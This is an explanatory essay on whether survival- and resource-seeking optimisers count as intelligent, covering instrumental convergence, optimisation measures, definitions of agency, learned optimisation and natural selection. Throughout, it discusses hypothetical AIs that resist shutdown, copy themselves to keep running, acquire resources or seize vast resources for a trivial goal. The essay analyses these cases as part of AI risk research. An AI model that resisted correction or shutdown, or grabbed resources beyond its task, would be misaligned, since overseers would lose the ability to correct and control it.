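# Does an optimiser that seeks survival and resources count as intelligent, and does the answer matter for AI risk?

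## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

An optimiser is a system that pushes the world towards a small set of outcomes, from many starting points and despite disturbances. For example, a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, and a chess program steers the game towards a win. Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity start from the claim that a capable enough optimiser will protect itself and gather resources, whatever its goal. If that is right, a powerful AI could be dangerous even when the goal its builders choose looks harmless.

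A system that keeps itself running and takes in more and more resources may or may not be intelligent. A machine that resists being shut down and keeps acquiring computers seems intelligent. But bindweed also grows back after a gardener cuts it down and spreads into the next bed, where it takes the light and water that other plants need, and hardly anyone considers bindweed intelligent.

People often treat three questions as one. Does optimisation lead a system to seek survival and resources, and for which goals? Does a system that seeks them count as intelligent? Does the danger depend on whether the system counts as intelligent? Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, someone might accept that almost any capable AI would resist shutdown, and fear such an AI, but refuse to call it intelligent.

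Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, thinks roughly that combination is coherent. In *Optimization* (2008), he imagines an AI that some people dismiss as mechanical and so "not really intelligent". He argues that if it works out a series of actions that wipes out humanity, everyone is just as dead. He thinks the notion of a powerful optimisation process is all one needs to discuss AI that could help or harm people on a global scale.

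This argument is convincing about the word "intelligent", but less convincing about the abilities people mean by it. A gardener can dig out bindweed partly because the plant cannot foresee the spade. A system that could foresee attempts to remove it would be much harder to remove. So if a definition of intelligence requires an ability such as foresight or quick learning, whether a system meets that definition is some evidence of how dangerous it is.

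### Goals, and the means that serve most of them

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The AI would want to keep running and to have sensors and memory, but only because they help it finish the count.

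Survival can be a final goal or an instrumental one. Humans seem to value their own survival for its own sake. An artificial agent might not, but it could still have a reason to survive, because it can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists. That reason is weaker when the goal is nearly complete or when others will finish the job anyway. The agent also doesn't have to preserve any particular machine, because software can copy itself and a copy with the same final goal can pursue it just as well. Bostrom therefore treats preserving an agent's final goals as in a sense more fundamental than preserving the agent itself.

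Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same instrumental goals are useful for very different final goals. Bostrom argues that achieving any of several instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of realising its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He says this implies that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, preserving one's final goals, better cognition, better technology, and resources.

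Bostrom qualifies the thesis, which people who cite it sometimes forget. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or whose rivals already hold everything within reach. He also dislikes the word "drive", which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had used for these tendencies, because it suggests a psychological urge. We wouldn't say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, when most do it to avoid trouble.

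Bostrom's statement infers one claim from another with the word "implying", and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would in fact be likely to pursue those means. Thorstad adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that they would pursue them far enough that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument that AI threatens human extinction or permanent subjection needs something like this last claim, and Thorstad thinks defenders of such arguments have mostly argued for the weaker ones.

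Thorstad uses money as an everyday example. Money is useful for nearly anything a person might want, so Goal Realization holds for money if it holds for anything. Most people also go to some trouble to get it, so Goal Pursuit holds too. But few people rob banks. Thorstad would not rob one tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people try to gain total control over humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

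In the bank robbery example, other values outweigh the money. The sand-counting AI has no other values by stipulation, so it seems much safer to infer that it will pursue whatever is useful for its goal. Thorstad can accept this, but he objects that someone still has to show that real AI systems will care so little about anything else, and a definition of usefulness cannot show that. He also mentions, but leaves aside, that many of these arguments assume a good model of an artificial agent will represent it as having goals and optimising for them, which may be false.

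Bostrom's thesis also doesn't cover bindweed. It concerns agents that recognise when something would help them reach their goals, and he expects more intelligent agents to do this more reliably. Bindweed recognises nothing, so its spreading and regrowth must have another kind of explanation. Evidence that a system gathers resources is therefore not by itself evidence that it reasoned its way to doing so.

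### Counting optimisation in bits

To compare optimisers as different as a plant and a chess program, it would help to have a number. Yudkowsky proposes one in *Optimization* and in a companion post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List every outcome that could have occurred. Rank the outcomes by how well they serve the system's goal. Count those that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divide by the total. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target the system has hit. Taking the logarithm turns the fraction into bits:

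bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a panel has ten switches, each either up or down, giving 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings. A device leaves the panel in the setting that ranks highest for its goal. Only 1 setting in 1,024 is that good, and log₂ 1,024 is 10, so the outcome shows 10 bits of optimisation. If the device had reached only the fourth-best setting, 4 in 1,024 would have been at least as good, which is 1 in 256, or 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million.

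Ten bits from a single trial could be luck, since someone flipping the switches at random would do as well about once in 1,024 attempts. The number of bits also depends on which outcomes one considers possible and how likely each was to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, makes this explicit by starting from a default distribution, which describes the outcomes one would expect if the system did nothing or took some standard action.

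A high optimisation score is not the same as intelligence, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it is. Readers who commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave good examples of the difference. One asked for a string of ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a program of a few lines can print either one and score 9,999,999 bits. Producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song scores fewer bits, because far more strings qualify, though it is plainly harder. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, without being any cleverer than before.

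Yudkowsky describes intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, where efficiency is the amount of optimisation divided by the resources used. This excludes brute-force search, which can find the best answer to almost anything but may have to run for a very long time. The bank password is harder to exclude because using it takes almost no resources. It would have to be excluded for lack of breadth, but money is useful in many domains.

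A third example from the same discussion matters more for questions of risk. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next flip. Half of the ordinary outcomes satisfy that goal, so the AI can score only about one bit. It might still vaporise the coin and then build a vast structure around the sun to power its efforts to check that the coin is gone. By Yudkowsky's measure this AI is a weak optimiser, because the measure depends only on how small the target was. It leaves out what the AI did to the world along the way, including any resources it seized.

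### What people mean by intelligence

Definitions of intelligence are numerous, but four families of them cover most of what people say about optimisers and AI risk.

The broadest definition of intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007). *Universal Intelligence* looks for what psychologists' definitions have in common, arrives at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns this into a formula. The range of environments matters because it forces the agent to cope with situations it could not have anticipated. The choice of goals matters too. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They meant this as a warning about tests for animals, but it applies directly to any attempt to infer intelligence from an ability to survive and multiply.

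François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs benchmarks, thinks performance is the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from the ones it practised on. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. By this definition, when a training procedure produces a neural network that plays one game, the candidate for intelligence is the procedure, since the finished network no longer learns and is only a skill.

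The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies the idea to a set of small video games that come without instructions. It scores a player by the number of moves it needs to solve a game the first time it plays, so blindly trying one option after another counts as less intelligent than forming a theory and acting on it. A machine may compute for any length of time between moves without affecting its score. One worry about this family is that it is too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on rival definitions of general AI, suggests that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

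Chollet also notes that biological evolution and markets fit many broad definitions of intelligence, since one can describe them as flexible systems that achieve goals in varied conditions. People still don't call them intelligent, because they do not resemble humans enough. Some of the reluctance to call the weed, or any other odd optimiser, intelligent may have no better basis.

A third family divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare intelligence to an engine, because anything that does the work qualifies, whatever is inside it. The stock market predicts short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers the play on a chessboard. As predictors improve, their forecasts tend to agree, because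 there is only one reality to check them against. Nothing similar makes skilled steerers pursue the same goal, so two excellent generals can seek opposite outcomes in the same war.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile magazine review of the book, objects that this definition assumes its conclusion. If intelligence includes steering, the review argues, then every sufficiently intelligent system reshapes the world by definition, yet an economist can understand markets without directing them. The objection is fair to the extent that no definition can show that a good predictor will start to steer. But Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't object to other definitions in other contexts, and their warning is about systems that both predict and steer. Whether companies build such systems doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined.

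The fourth family requires more than skill at reaching goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds efficient means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which they take to include reflecting on one's goals and revising them. For example, a person raised to devote their life to counting sand could come to wonder whether this was a good way to spend it. Bostrom deliberately uses "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. *ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, but this requires less than reflection, because the player only has to work out what counts as winning, not whether winning is worthwhile. Philosophers still dispute whether a machine could be clever enough to take over the world and yet never question its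 goal.

A common view among people who write about AI risk is that all intelligences are optimisers but not all optimisers are intelligences. Thermostats make the second claim easy to accept. The first depends largely on how intelligence is defined. It is almost automatically true if intelligence means achieving goals or includes steering the world towards an outcome, but much less obvious if intelligence means understanding. A forum post, *What is the connection between the concepts of intelligence and optimization?*, gives the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It would contain superb models of the world but does not seem to steer the world towards any outcome.

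Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they set the case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that good prediction itself requires steering, because a predictor of the physical world has to design experiments, change its plans when the equipment falls short, and choose which thoughts to think first. The Reason review replies that this shows only that a system without agency cannot make certain predictions, and that a weather model able to run experiments would still not control the weather. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that steering is a matter of degree and that a predictor needs some of it, but not necessarily much.

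A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the case of a vastly intelligent AI on a computer that has sensors and a power supply but cannot affect anything outside itself. The AI can only think about what it would do. It would have no intelligence under a definition based on optimisation, which seems wrong. Connecting the same computer to the internet or a robot arm would immediately change its power to steer the world, but not what it knows.

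## A bottle cap, a thermostat and a chess program: what makes something an optimiser

A cap makes it much more likely that water stays in a bottle. Without one, the water would evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. Hardly anyone would conclude that the cap optimises for water in the bottle, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why it doesn't without also ruling out a thermostat or a chess program.

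In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan argues against defining a system as optimising for something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. The bottle cap, an example he credits to Abram Demski, fits this definition. So does Filan's liver, with his bank balance as the goal, because he couldn't earn money without a working liver, and it is hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. But it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance. It breaks down waste and makes proteins, and his income happens to depend on that.

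Filan explains the cap by its history. Somebody wanted water to stay in bottles and designed a rigid object to keep it there, so the designer did the optimising rather than the cap.

The same definition also misses some optimisers, as Filan later noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. It relies on comparing the world with and without a system, which is a poor guide to what the system is doing. Suppose a house has a spare thermostat that takes over the moment the main one fails. Removing the main thermostat would leave the temperature unchanged, so the main thermostat doesn't count as an optimiser under this definition, even though it switches the boiler on and off all day.

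### Moving towards a target despite disturbances

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks instead at what happens when someone interferes. His definition covers a whole optimising system, which includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on. Such a system moves towards a small set of outcomes, which he calls its target configurations. It reaches them, despite disturbances, from a larger set of starting points, which he calls its basin of attraction.

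His clearest example is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. The program starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero only when x² = 2. The slope of that expression is 4x(x² − 2), or −4 at the first guess. The program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from each guess, so the second guess is 1.004, and later guesses gradually approach 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still returns to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed its data like this. A guess of −3 is outside the basin, though, and leads the program to −1.414, the other number whose square is 2.

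The bottle's target configurations are those with all the water inside. The cap keeps the water there, but if someone moves a drop outside, nothing brings it back. The basin is no larger than the target, so the bottle and cap are not an optimising system. Flint compares them to a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece without moving towards anything.

A thermostat does qualify as an optimiser if the system includes its boiler and the room. The target is a room temperature of about 20 degrees, and the basin includes any lower temperature from which the boiler can warm the room to that target. If someone briefly opens a window, the room cools and then recovers. A chess program also qualifies if the system includes the board and the opponent. The targets are positions in which the program has given checkmate, and the opponent's moves are the disturbances. A strong program beats most people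 whatever they play, whereas a printed list of winning moves would fail as soon as the opponent played a move that wasn't on it.

Flint's definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, though only weakly, because a fence would stop it. A robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. A reader of Filan's post made a similar point by imagining a super-intelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. Unlike an ordinary cap, it would stay on even if people did their best to remove it.

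Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial does this, and reversing a sign in the right line of code could make a chess program play to lose. No comparably small change would send the ball somewhere else. Flint suggests that being this easy to redirect may be close to what people mean when they call something an agent.

However, he prefers not to ask which part of a system is "the optimiser". A thermostat in a drawer regulates nothing, and a growing tree has no separate part that does the optimising. To him, asking whether the liver is an optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. His approach is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a process will resist interference, but less helpful to someone who has an AI's code and must decide whether to run it. Filan wanted a definition for that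 decision, one that people could check without first watching what the system does.

### Searching for an action, or following a rule that a search produced

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser by its internal structure. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A conventional chess program does this when it generates possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions. The bottle cap does no searching, although its designer searched for a good shape. A simple thermostat doesn't search either, because it just follows a rule that an engineer chose, "if the room is too cold, switch on the boiler". So the thermostat is not an optimiser by this definition,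 even though it drives an optimising system in Flint's sense. Hubinger and colleagues classify most plants the same way, because plants carry out rules that natural selection has already picked.

The distinction matters most when circumstances change. A fixed rule may stop working outside the conditions it was selected for, whereas a search can find an action nobody has tried that serves whatever objective the system contains. Hubinger and colleagues imagine developers who train an agent to reach doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to look for routes to red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would then navigate skilfully to some other red object. The researchers acknowledge that they are assuming search produces coherent goals of this kind, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such goals.

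Chess also shows how hard it can be to tell a search from a rule. Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. Its developers train the network to predict which moves the search will favour. Without the search, the network still plays well, choosing each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network alone therefore looks like a rule that earlier searches produced.

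Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave a network about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version could not. They could read the player's best move after the opponent's reply from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced its activity at the square where that later move would land with activity from a slightly altered position. In one layer, this reduced the odds of the correct immediate move, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Doing the same at most other squares had much less effect. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of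 play, which is closer to a real search.

But a network can look ahead and still not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network favoured after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the last layers lean towards safer play. When the researchers pushed the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. So finding something like a search inside a system is not enough to predict what the system will do, because a learned habit may override the search.

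### Goals as useful descriptions

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways an observer can predict a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, the observer traces the electricity through the computer's circuits. In the design stance, the observer works out what its program will do. In the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and asks what move would be best. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent did better to treat the machine as a rational player.

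Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that this method gives no new predictive power when applied to a lectern. He is answering the worry that goals would be everywhere if they belonged to anything the method predicts. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay. But we already knew what the lectern would do, and made up the desire to fit. We could say in the same way that a bottle cap wants to remain on its bottle.

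It is less clear whether a thermostat is an optimiser. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees helps someone who doesn't know how it works, but an engineer can explain what it does without mentioning goals. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition, that an explanation in terms of goals should unite behaviours that no single mechanism unites. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensations, and no one chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, because the same mechanism closes the switch every time.

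Dennett treats the thermostat as a very poor example of a believer, but one that engineers could gradually improve. The same device would regulate the water level if someone attached it to a water tank, so nothing inside it is about heat in particular. If engineers let it see people shivering, teach it that Winnipeg is cold in December, and have it buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, each addition makes it harder to give the device a different job without rebuilding it. Eventually, Dennett thinks, it really has beliefs about heat and about the room it heats.

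Filan rejects definitions on which an optimiser is something people can predict only by assuming it has a goal, because they fail once someone has the source code and can calculate the behaviour mechanically. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that a stockbroker could order the same 500 shares in countless different ways, with much the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. This is a good reply to the charge that goals exist only in the observer's mind, but it doesn't give Filan a way to identify goals from the code.

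### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to turn the idea of acting for a reason into an experiment. They start with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water well, but only by accident, since it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule for what they do in each situation) if their actions influenced the world differently.

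Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two figures swap. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

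The mouse might have changed direction for some unrelated reason, so Kenton and colleagues also ask whether it would still respond to the cheese's location if its choice had no effect on anything. If it wouldn't, it was responding because of what its choice could achieve. A similar test separates final goals from instrumental ones. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

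To apply the test to a thermostat, suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the switch and wiring alone. When the room drops below 20 degrees, the thermostat closes the switch and keeps it closed, even as the room gets colder. It does not adapt to the new effect of its action, so by itself it is not an agent. But if the designers had known that the switch would control a cooler, they would probably have made the thermostat close it when the room was too warm. The thermostat and its design process together do adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent. The same reasoning applies to the bottle cap. An existing cap will not grow to fit a wider bottle, but a manufacturer who knew about the wider bottles would make larger caps.

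Kenton and colleagues likewise argue that in most game-playing systems that learn by trial and error, the agent is the training process and not the finished player, because the system's policy no longer changes once developers stop training it. A chess program that searches is harder to classify. Suppose the rules change so that knights move like bishops, and someone enters the new rule into the program's list of legal moves. Its search will now choose different moves without any other alteration. One could describe this as informing the program of the change or as redesigning it, and whether the program counts as an agent depends on which description we choose.

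The test also depends on what the experimenter decides to measure. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese and records only where the mouse ends up, the analysis will label the mouse's position as what it values. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this. They have made Dennett's idea much more precise, but someone still has to choose what the model includes.

### An open question

In a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, Stewart Leland Jansen asked whether there was an accepted threshold or whether the distinction depended on the observer. The reply was that the exact distinction is still an open research question. Roughly, a system is more like an optimiser the more reliably it reaches the same target from different starting points and despite obstacles. That is close to Flint's view, and Jansen came to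 think that the distinction was a matter of degree.

The reply also described base models as clearly intelligent but only weak optimisers. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to act as an assistant. Changing the opening prompt can make a base model do something radically different, whereas AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, tries to win every game. If this is right, a system can have broad abilities without pushing the world towards any particular outcome. A base model does have a constant target, which is a likely continuation of whatever text it receives, but that target barely constrains what happens in the world outside the text, so the example still seems a good one.

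None of these definitions requires a system to seek survival or resources. A chess program defends its king but does nothing to protect its power cable. Flint points out that a robot may cope with large changes to its surroundings and fail after a tiny change to its own code. Dennett comes closest to including survival, because he would assume that people want it and that creatures shaped by natural selection do not normally want their own destruction. But he takes a chess computer's goals from the game. Evidence that a system is an optimiser in any of these senses is therefore not enough to show that it will protect itself. That requires more specific evidence, such as evidence about its goal, what it knows about its situation, or the process that produced it.

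The definitions also don't measure how well a system copes with the unfamiliar. Flint's idea of robustness comes close, but a system can be robust because its makers foresaw every disturbance. A critical review beneath his essay argues that agency is optimisation plus learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer warns that if learning isn't required, a category of "optimisation risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from AI. Kenton and colleagues require a system to adapt, but they measure its behaviour after it has finished learning. Their test doesn't distinguish a mouse that needs three trials to find the moved cheese from one that needs three thousand, although the quicker mouse is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

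## Natural selection: an optimiser that cannot look ahead

Bindweed grows back after a gardener cuts it down because, in earlier generations, plants that grew back left more descendants than plants that didn't. The plant didn't have to foresee the gardener. Natural selection works without plans or any description of a goal, yet it produces organisms that are very good at defending themselves and gathering resources.

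In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks takes three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, descendants resemble the individuals they come from, and some variants spread faster than others. A replicator is anything that copies itself, or that something else copies, with variations that affect how often this happens. Genes are the standard example.

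Suppose half the bindweed plants in a field can regrow from a piece of root and half can't. With regular weeding, a plant that can regrow leaves three descendants on average, and a plant that can't leaves one. The share of plants that can regrow rises from a half to three quarters in one generation, then to nine tenths, then to 27 in 28. The Price equation gives the general rule. In its simplest form, which assumes that descendants inherit the trait unchanged, it is:

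change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with the number of descendants ÷ average number of descendants

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If a plant scores 1 when it can regrow and 0 when it can't, the covariance in the first generation is 0.5 and the average number of descendants is 2, so the share of plants that can regrow rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25. The equation has no terms specific to genes or living things, so it applies to anything that varies and leaves successors.

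The weedy field fits Flint's definition of an optimising system. The target is a field full of plants that regrow, and if a flood kills most of those plants, their share climbs again afterwards. But the target changes with the conditions, so if the gardener moves away and large roots become a waste of energy, their share falls. Also, no single process steers all of nature. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky says there are as many "evolutions" as breeding populations, which is why foxes are good at catching rabbits and rabbits are good at escaping foxes.

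Gathering resources doesn't require a plan either. The bacterium *E. coli* can't steer, because it is too small to tell left from right. It swims forward for a while and then tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often when food is becoming more plentiful, so on average it moves towards food. Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025) uses this example in *Survival*, a chapter of *What Is Intelligence?*, to show how little machinery a creature needs to behave as if it had a purpose.

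Selection produces self-defence only to the extent that it spreads the genes responsible. Bees, for example, die defending the hive. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that makes an animal give up one unit of food to provide its brother with three can spread, because brothers share half their genes and half of three is more than one. Old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out. A quick death would be kinder and wouldn't reduce the spread of their genes, but selection doesn't favour it because these elephants will have no more calves either way.

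### Two reasons to stay alive

An animal runs from a fire because animals that didn't run had fewer descendants. A sand-counting AI that copies itself to a second computer is also avoiding destruction, but it does so because it has worked out that it can't finish counting if it no longer exists.

Agüera y Arcas describes an animal's reason for avoiding death as something like a tautology, since creatures that failed to avoid it are not around to be observed. He points out that an individual creature could not have learned this aversion through punishment, because the only punishment in natural selection is death, and a dead creature can't learn.

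A drive that comes from selection can outlast its usefulness. Calories were reliably scarce for our ancestors, so genes for loving them spread, and people still love them where food is plentiful. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky similarly points out that people enjoy sex while using contraception, because the brain doesn't check whether it will lead to children. A person may also want to go on living after achieving all their goals.

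A drive to survive that comes from reasoning should disappear when survival stops being useful, for example because a more reliable machine has taken over the count. Researchers could test for this much as Kenton and colleagues tested the mouse, by changing the setup so that the system's survival no longer affects whether its task gets done, then checking whether it still protects itself.

Selection also prepares creatures mainly for the dangers their ancestors met. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when threatened, which protects it against a fox but not a car. A system that can reason about its own destruction could prepare for a danger it has only read about. Humans inherit a fear of death and can also reason about it, which may be why people so easily assume that the two go together.

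### Is selection itself intelligent?

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that new results formally connect evolution with learning. Learning theory explains how small adjustments can store knowledge from past experience and so guide later behaviour. They think evolution may work the same way, and that this might explain how it produces such apparently intelligent designs.

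*Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (Watson, 2016), a popular account, uses the example of an animal's legs. A mutation can make a leg longer or shorter, but mutations can also affect whether the front and back legs change length together. If they do, a single mutation can make the whole animal taller. Otherwise, making it taller takes several mutations, and the animal may be worse off with only some of them. Past selection can therefore leave a species with useful building blocks that make later problems easier to solve. Watson argues that selection changes the connections between genes in the direction that increases fitness, much as training changes the connections in a neural network in the direction that increases reward.

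Selection can't respond to an environment that hasn't arrived yet. But Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues suggest in *How evolution learns to generalise* that it can prepare a species for one without foresight, because a new environment often has something in common with earlier ones. A student who has understood the method behind last year's exam questions can answer this year's without having seen them. Similarly, a species whose legs already grow in proportion is partly prepared for any environment that favours a different height.

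*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) argues that networks of genes, chemical reactions or species can become better adapted without natural selection, and that selection may sometimes only preserve the resulting adaptations. If so, some of the apparent intelligence of selection comes from the way organisms are built.

Yudkowsky thinks evolution has no mind, and the human eye is one of his examples. The light-sensitive cells are at the back of the retina and the nerves emerge from the front, so the nerves have to pass back through the retina, which causes a blind spot. An engineer would turn the retina round and reroute the nerves at the same time. No single mutation does both, and an animal with a half-rebuilt eye would be blind and leave fewer descendants, however good the finished eye might have been.

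Watson says explicitly that the intelligent part of evolution isn't foresight, so the disagreement is mostly about whether learning without foresight counts as intelligence. Selection seems to be a slow learner that can't plan. By Chollet's definition, a species that adapts to new conditions in fewer generations than it once needed has become a slightly more efficient learner, though still a very slow one. If intelligence requires predicting the results of an action before taking it, selection has none. Selection also has no way of reflecting on its goals.

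Natural selection produces drug-resistant infections, which are dangerous whether or not we call selection intelligent. But its lack of foresight gives doctors an advantage. An opponent that could plan might prepare for a drug before meeting it, and selection can't. Suppose one bacterium in a hundred million resists a certain drug, and one in a hundred million resists a second drug that works differently. If doctors give the drugs one after the other, the resistant bacteria can multiply at each stage. If they give both together, and resistance to one is unrelated to resistance to the other, only one bacterium in ten thousand trillion will survive.

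The same dispute arises about the organisms that selection produces. Dennett describes them as having "competence without comprehension". A common example is termites, which build elaborate mounds without understanding architecture. Agüera y Arcas thinks the distinction is less profound than it sounds. Most baseball players can't explain the equations for a ball's path, but he regards explaining them as just another skill, and plenty of people who have it can't hit a ball. He is right that neither skill guarantees the other, but someone who knows the equations can work out how a ball would fly on the Moon, where a player's trained instincts would mislead him. Comprehension in this sense affects what a creature can do in unfamiliar conditions, and so how hard it would be to stop.

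### Does intelligence need something to lose?

Some philosophers think purpose comes from survival. Hans Jonas, in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), contrasts living things with objects that simply last. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but a cell falls apart unless it keeps taking in matter and energy. Events can therefore be good or bad for the cell in a way that they can't be for the stone. The enactivists, including Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, built a theory of mind on this idea. In their view, sugar is food only because some organism, such as a bacterium, needs it.

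In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose giving robots needs of this kind. Homeostasis is how a living thing keeps its internal conditions within the limits it needs to survive. A robot with a soft, easily damaged body and sensors that register the damage could do something similar. Man and Damasio expect this to give the robot its own reason to prefer some actions to others, and to help it cope with varied surroundings.

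Agüera y Arcas also starts with homeostasis. He describes a bacterium by what it senses outside itself (X), its hidden internal state (H), such as how much food it has left, and what it does (O). A successful bacterium embodies a model of how likely different combinations of these are, which he writes as P(X, H, O). For example, if it senses more food and keeps swimming, its reserves will probably rise. Bacteria starve less often if their models are more accurate or take less energy to run. He considers using such a model to keep H within safe limits the most rudimentary form of intelligence.

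If this line of thought is right, a system with nothing at stake has no goals of its own. Such a system can still be very capable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, began with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Hendrycks reports that it was beating typical human players after two hours. It had no body to maintain, and losing a game did it no harm. If intelligence means skill, or even the ability to acquire a skill, a system doesn't seem to need anything at stake to be intelligent.

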